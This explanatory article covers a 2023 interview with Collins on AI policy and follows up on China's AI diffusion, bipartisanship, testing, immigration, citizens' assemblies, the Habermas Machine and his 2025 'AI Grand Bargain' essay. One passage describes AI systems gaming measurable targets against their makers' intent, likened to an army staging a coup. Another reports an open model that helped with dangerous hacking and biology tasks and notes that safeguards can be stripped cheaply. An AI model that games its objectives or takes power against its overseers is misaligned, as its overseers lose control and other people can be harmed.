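Collins thought Americans often had China's strengths backwards. Many believed that China could copy but not innovate, perhaps because it had succeeded in manufacturing other countries' inventions in the 1990s and 2000s. He preferred the view of Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese AI. Ding separates innovation from diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, and argues that diffusion matters more for national power. In the 1800s, commentators thought the United States was terrible at inventing things but good at copying and spreading them, and it became the leading industrial power.

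Ding compares how countries rank on invention with how they rank on adoption. Signs of invention include research spending by a country's biggest firms and the quality of its top universities, while signs of adoption include access to information technology and links between universities and industry. China ranks much higher on invention than on adoption. Collins concluded that America's ability to spread new technology was one of its big advantages.

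The House investigation offers some unexpected support for this view. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. They help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer anything. The chairmen took this as a sign of growing dependence, but it also shows American companies quickly putting Chinese inventions to use, as Ding's argument would lead one to expect.

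Some evidence points the other way. China's government now has a strategy for spreading its models abroad, and Chinese researchers quoted by the chairmen describe it as binding foreign users to a Chinese "ecosystem". At home, the State Grid Corporation of China, an electricity company, published 1,834 AI papers from 2019 to 2024, more than Meta or Nvidia, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory. That suggests interest in AI well beyond China's technology firms, although a paper about using AI on a power grid doesn't show that anyone is using it there.

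By 2025 Collins was less confident about one part of AI's diffusion in the United States. He and Buchanan feared that the country would invent AI and then fail to bring it into its armed forces. They cited as a warning the tank, which Britain and France developed in the First World War and Germany used better in the Second.

### Misconceptions about China

Collins also disputed that Chinese companies take all their orders from the state. Most big companies have a Communist Party committee, and they have closer ties to the government than American companies do, but they compete fiercely and often want different things than officials do. He thought Xi Jinping's crackdown on technology firms could be read as a sign of this, since the Party would have little need to discipline companies that already did what it wanted. Shortly before the interview, Ding translated a paper that Collins believed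 came from Alibaba's research arm and a government think tank. The paper favoured softer AI rules, closer to the American approach.

Buchanan and Collins took a harder line in their 2025 essay, writing that Beijing had "gained an edge by fusing its AI industry with its national security apparatus". This doesn't strictly conflict with Collins's earlier statement, since a company can compete for customers and still work for the military. But someone who read only the essay would get a picture close to the one he complained about in 2023.

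Collins called Western reporting on China's social credit system, which supposedly gives every citizen a single score for their behaviour, "almost total nonsense". He didn't mean that China was free. Its surveillance was vast, and for several years the government had spent more on internal security than on defence.

The last misconception was that nobody in China worried about AI safety. Collins said some people did, though probably fewer than in the West. In August 2026 Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 and gave safety as a reason. ChinaTechNews's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, believed no Chinese laboratory had publicly done this before. Safety practice is still uneven. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*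 reports that the previous version, GLM-5.2, refused none of the dangerous hacking and biology tasks it received in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI. The House chairmen wrote that once the weights of such a model are public, anyone can strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

### Would rivalry with China keep AI out of party politics?

A listener asked whether AI policy would become partisan. Wiblin expected it to, but didn't know which side each party would take. Collins wanted to say no, but he remembered that vaccines had become partisan too. He had one "somewhat depressing" reason for hope, which was that competition with China was one of the few things Republicans and Democrats still agreed on, and they might treat AI as a way to win it.

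Chip controls looked like the best example of bipartisan agreement. Trump introduced them in his first term and Biden greatly expanded them. Trump reversed course in July 2025, which Buchanan and Collins blamed on heavy lobbying by industry and described as the start of "dismantling this area of bipartisan consensus". Both men had worked for Biden, and their essay also criticises Trump on energy and immigration. But the sharper disagreement on China has been between Trump and members of his own party. The chairmen who warned about Chinese models in 2026 were Republicans, and Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported that they wanted to bar those models from federal contract work.

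The parties have divided more clearly over domestic AI rules, as Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order showed. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. Fear of losing to China evidently did not deter them. The same month, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). That bill got further than the Sanders-Casar bill, much as Collins would have guessed.

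He had also seen the parties fail to act on a policy they both supported. Both wanted more high-skilled immigration, he said, but because each knew the other wanted it, each withheld its support to bargain for something else. One party would ask for more asylum seekers in return, and the other for a border wall. AI bills could stall in the same way, even if nobody in Congress wants China to win.

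## Which AI policies did Collins favour, and how should the public be consulted?

Collins thought that the way someone described an AI risk affected how seriously officials took it. He said in the interview that by 2023 officials would listen to worries they'd have dismissed as "sci-fi" a couple of years earlier, but that it still helped not to sound like science fiction. He suggested opening with a question such as whether a terrorist group could use a particular AI ability to kill a huge number of people. Security officials already worried about that kind of threat, especially after the attacks of 2001 and the pandemic. He expected the story of the AI that makes paperclips to be much less persuasive.

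Misalignment needed more explaining. It is a principal–agent problem, like that of a manager who rewards staff for the number of reports they write and gets plenty of reports, but not necessarily good ones. An AI system trained to meet a measurable target can likewise meet it at the expense of what its makers wanted. Wiblin suggested comparing a rogue AI to an army that stages a coup because its goals differ from the government's, and Collins thought that worked too. He also noticed that many officials already worried about particular cases, such as a system that turns out racist although nobody intended it, without using the word "alignment". A manager can usually fire a bad employee, so the office comparison may lead officials to think misalignment is just as easy to fix, a drawback Collins didn't discuss.

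Collins advised technical people to read political news, avoid abstraction and appeal to incentives that officials already have. For example, an official worried about China might support safety research if it would bring the US scientific prestige and a reputation for reliable products. He admitted that this approach meant being willing to "cheapen yourself a little bit", and warned against taking it too far. It could also backfire, since an official who funds safety to beat China has little reason to support a safety measure that slows American companies.

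### Policies nearly everyone could accept

Collins first recommended more contact between AI companies and the government, because people in San Francisco and Washington used different language. He also wanted public money for safety and ethics research, on everything from the alignment of future systems to discrimination by present ones. He argued that companies would do too little of this research on their own, since much of the benefit goes to other people. Spending was so far below a sensible maximum that he saw little danger of spending too much. People who disagreed about how to divide the money might still agree on a fair procedure, perhaps with the help of a citizens' assembly.

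Collins called clearer standards and testing for AI "as close to a no-brainer as you can get". Cars and medicines have to pass tests before people can use them, but non-experts had almost no trusted way to tell when an AI system was safe to rely on. He was open to binding rules, voluntary guidance or something like food nutrition labels, and had no strong view on which should come first. If private bodies did the testing, someone would have to stop the industry from capturing them.

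Collins also favoured a less obvious choice, privacy-preserving machine learning, which lets a developer train a model on sensitive data without seeing it. In federated learning, for example, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own computers and sends back only the changes to the model. Other methods compute on encrypted data, or add random noise so that nobody can work out facts about an individual patient. Collins thought these techniques could help detect tumours in mammograms more accurately without giving patients' records to a company. Inspectors might use similar tools to check a model's abilities, or the size of a training run, without collecting anything else. The techniques usually require a lot of extra computing, which the open-source group OpenMined was trying to reduce.

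Collins also considered high-skilled immigration an almost obvious policy to support. He called the number of people who want to move to the United States a "latent superpower" that the country wastes. Emigrants often benefit their home countries too, by sending back money and knowledge. He conceded that someone who wanted AI to advance more slowly might object. He also agreed with two of Wiblin's suggestions, interpretability research (understanding what happens inside a model) and very strong security for frontier models. Better interpretability would help with faulty products now and more dangerous systems later, while security would keep models away from terrorists and foreign governments.

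Collins liked the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights but thought the government would eventually need to put its aims into law. Congress has not done so. He pointed out that the Blueprint and the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, dealt almost entirely with everyday harms from existing systems and hardly at all with the alignment of superintelligence.

### What became of testing and immigration

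Testing has advanced further than most of the policies on Collins's list. NIST's framework is still voluntary, but in 2025 Buchanan and Collins called the Commerce Department's testing center "a valuable initial step" and noted that some companies had agreed to let it examine new systems before release. The center focuses on national security, which helps officials more than the ordinary users Collins had in mind. Those users still can't look up a widely trusted label before relying on a chatbot.

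Immigration policy later moved away from what Collins favoured. The Biden administration had made AI a priority field for visas and widened the criteria for top scientists. During the 2024 campaign Trump said foreign graduates of American colleges should get green cards automatically, but in September 2025 his administration announced a $100,000 fee on applications for H-1B visas, the usual visa for skilled workers. Buchanan and Collins cited a preliminary forecast that international enrolment at American universities would fall by 30 to 40 percent that year. They also cited a Georgetown study of research from 2010 to 2021, which found that 70 percent of top AI researchers based in the United States were born abroad. Their essay is openly critical of Trump, but these figures make it easy to see why Collins gave immigration so much weight.

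### Security against openness

Collins thought the harder policy choices, unlike those above, often set security against openness and competition. Someone very worried about existential risk would want a few developers working closely with the government. Someone less worried would want researchers and small companies to have access to the best models. Part of the case for such access, Collins thought, was that this kind of openness had tended to go with healthy, open societies. No compromise fully satisfies both sides, because a developer can't publish a model's weights and also keep them from terrorists.

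This helps explain the hostility between people focused on existential risk and people in AI ethics, which Collins considered mostly counterproductive. The two groups also felt they were competing for money and attention. He thought some people in the first group had a "totalising" attitude, as if a small reduction in the risk of extinction outweighed every other concern. He added that the group was not very representative by ethnicity or geography, so it could easily miss harms that other people had good reason to fear. He urged the podcast's listeners, many of whom he assumed were focused on existential risk, to pay more attention to AI ethics.

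Wiblin replied that the argument depended on how likely catastrophe was. Putting openness first makes sense if the chance of extinction is 1 in 10,000, he said, but if it is 1 in 2, worrying about competition law looks absurd next to "4 billion expected deaths".

Wiblin's numbers don't settle as much as he suggested. With 8 billion people alive, a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction still means 800,000 expected deaths. A security rule that removed a tenth of the risk would prevent 400 million expected deaths on the high estimate of 50% and 80,000 on the low one. Someone who cared only about expected deaths might accept a burdensome rule in either case, so a person who rejects it at 1 in 10,000 either doubts that it would work or values openness for other reasons. Wiblin is right that a 5,000-fold difference in the estimate matters enormously, but people who agreed on the estimate could still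 disagree about the rule.

They may not agree on the estimate either. Wiblin described a recent study in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) discussed extinction risk at length without their views moving closer together. Collins hoped that shared safety benchmarks would give them more evidence to argue about. He also warned that many people in history had believed they were inventing the most important thing ever, and that the world would be much worse if everyone had set aside other values each time.

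### Why he wanted citizens to have more say

Apart from extinction, one of the dangers Collins cared about most was that AI would help autocracies entrench themselves. He did not expect the United States or Britain to become autocracies in the medium term, but he worried that governments were making more and more decisions with about as much guidance from citizens as decades ago. AI could greatly expand what a state can monitor, predict and control, and he wanted citizens' influence to grow along with those powers.

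He gave the example of the ballot, which he called "incredibly compressed". A voter who picks one of n options conveys at most log₂(n) bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Two candidates allow 1 bit, and eight allow 3. The average ballot carries less than the maximum when some options are more popular than others, such as about 0.47 bits when 90 percent of people vote for the same one of two parties. Ranking five candidates instead of picking one raises the limit from 2.3 bits to 6.9, because there are 120 possible orders. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that English carries about one bit per letter, so a 65-word paragraph contains roughly 300 bits, far more than a ballot.

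However, more information does not automatically mean more control, because an official can ignore a paragraph more easily than an election defeat. The calculation also leaves out citizens' influence through lawsuits, protests and letters. Collins said that treating democracy purely as a flow of information was almost certainly "reductive". He found the idea useful because machine learning might offer what he called "scalable nuance", which would give a whole country the kind of detailed discussion that ten people can have in a village.

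### Citizens' assemblies and AI mediators

Collins thought the public could be consulted without waiting for new technology. One existing method is the citizens' assembly, in which a randomly chosen group studies a question, hears from experts, discusses it and makes recommendations. Wiblin imagined paying 100 or 1,000 people to do this full time for months or years. Collins thought people were fairly good at saying which future they'd prefer but often didn't know which policy would lead there, and that a well-run discussion could help them connect the two. He also mentioned Taiwan's public consultation on how to regulate Uber.

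The economist Robin Hanson has proposed separating the two tasks entirely. Under his "futarchy", voters would choose representatives to define national goals, and betting markets would predict which policies would achieve them. Collins doubted that people could separate their values from their predictions so neatly, and thought conversation was a better way to tell them apart.

Among consultations on AI, Collins most praised the "alignment assemblies" of the Collective Intelligence Project, which asked members of the public what worried them about AI. They used an online platform but otherwise worked much like older citizens' assemblies. He also mentioned an OpenAI grant programme for democratic input into AI, which eventually funded ten teams. In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed the results and interviewed some of the teams. They found that the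 projects shared several rarely stated assumptions, and encouraged other kinds of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry. Outside participation matters because a company that pays for a consultation can also choose its questions.

DeepMind was working on a more ambitious idea, a language model that helps a group find a statement its members can all support. For *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues recruited 3,211 people in Britain and put them in small groups. Each person wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. One model drafted 16 statements, and another predicted how strongly each person would agree with each draft. The system combined these predictions to choose a statement.

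How the model combines people's ratings is a question of political philosophy. Suppose three people would give one statement 7, 7 and 1 out of 7, and another 5, 5 and 4. The first has the higher average, but the second is better for the unhappiest person. Collins had raised this choice with Wiblin. Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference between the rules they tried, though in groups of four or five the same draft may often win under either rule. When group members disagreed at the start, about 41 percent of the time the model found a statement that all of them at least somewhat agreed with. People whose opinions the researchers had secretly left out agreed less with the result, which suggests the model was using what the group had written and not just producing pleasant generalities.

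Collins worked on the larger follow-up, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). He is one of its 12 authors and is credited with helping to design the method, but not with running the experiments or writing the paper. He was not an author of the 2022 study, although the episode's page links to it. He told Wiblin that he was still collaborating with former DeepMind colleagues on a project like this, so he was partly recommending his own work.

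The researchers tested the system, called the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, with British participants, usually in groups of five. Participants wrote opinions averaging 65 words, ranked the machine's draft statements and criticised the top-ranked one, which the machine then revised. In a separate test, one member of each group wrote a rival statement, after some training and with the promise of a bonus. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time, a modest advantage over amateurs. The experiment did not include professional mediators.

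Tessler and colleagues found that people's opinions converged. They measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, and it grew by about eight percentage points on average. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone was on the same side rose from 23 to 39 percent. Agreement did not change when people only read each other's opinions. But groups also seemed to converge when the human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from mediation rather than from AI. Minorities made up 29 percent of the groups on average, but their views received a weight of 36 percent in the revised statements, so the machine did not just side with the majority.

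The researchers also held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. After three one-hour sessions, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39 to 51 percent, while opinions on Brexit did not change. Participants heard no expert testimony, though Collins thought such testimony would help people in an assembly connect policies with outcomes. The machine doesn't check facts, so its statement may repeat what a badly informed group believes.

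*Computation and Deliberation*, a December 2024 commentary in Communications of the ACM, accepted the statistics but argued that AI should support the human relationships that make democratic participation valuable. Tessler and colleagues had conceded that people who write privately to a machine don't get to know one another.

Members of the team discussed other problems in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2026). They began with a successful ordinary consultation, in which patients, doctors and advocates helped redesign the American system for allocating kidneys, but it took 20 years. An AI mediator could be much faster and could in principle handle very large groups, but it might misread people who write in non-standard English, and so favour the articulate. The paper recommends building fair voting rules into the system and continuously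 checking how it produces its statements. The experiments used small groups, so nobody yet knows whether the method works for a country.

### His doubts about his own idea

Collins had thought about many of these problems. He said that people already reject election results, even though almost anyone can understand that the candidate with the most votes wins. They could much more easily claim that an AI system "didn't listen to me". Wiblin asked what would stop someone from installing a machine that listened at great length and then always gave the same answer. Collins replied that people trust aeroplanes and supply chains they don't understand, but he didn't claim to have a solution.

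The DeepMind experiments offer partial protection, because participants ranked the statements and could reject a bad one. That protection weakens as the group grows. In a consultation of a million people, nobody could read all the opinions, and a statement that most people liked could still misrepresent what they had written.

Collins also raised the question of who should have a vote. If citizens could talk to a system, perhaps children could take part, or non-citizens, or someone speaking for animals or future generations. Laws also reflect the wishes of dead people, partly because no legislature has time to reconsider every law. An AI system might continuously update laws to reflect the wishes of people now alive, and society would then have to decide whether it wanted that. Collins preferred to experiment with the new tools alongside existing institutions, which he compared to putting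 a modern addition on an old building, like the one at the British Museum.

### The bargain he proposed in 2025

"The AI Grand Bargain", his essay with Buchanan, is much more about national strength. Collins and Buchanan argue that private money took American AI a long way, but further progress needs things only the government can provide or make easier. The most urgent is electricity. The essay cites Anthropic's estimate that American AI will need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses, and discloses that Buchanan advises Anthropic. Under their plan, the government would speed up permits and grid connections, while companies paid for the construction. The government would also admit more foreign talent, warn companies about foreign hackers and help them vet staff.

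In return, companies would help the military and intelligence agencies use AI, explain the technology to officials and put more effort into safety testing. Buchanan and Collins compare this arrangement to the American railways of the 1800s, which private companies mostly planned and built while the government arranged permits and set safety rules.

Much of this develops what Collins said in 2023 about contact with companies, testing, security and immigration. The essay also follows his advice on wording. It argues largely from rivalry with China, and it describes misalignment without naming it, as algorithms "taking actions that their creators do not intend". It leans towards security in the hard choice between security and openness, and it says companies that do national security work should meet standards like those for defence contractors.

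The essay gives the public a much smaller part. In 2023 Collins said he would worry about even "the most competent technocracy" if it didn't consult people widely. The essay mentions working with civil society and calls limits on domestic surveillance essential to public trust, but it proposes no citizens' assembly or other way for people to guide the decisions. A joint essay in a foreign policy journal may not show everything Collins believes. Still, the bargain would give the state much more capable tools, and in 2023 he wanted citizens' control over the state to grow at the same time.
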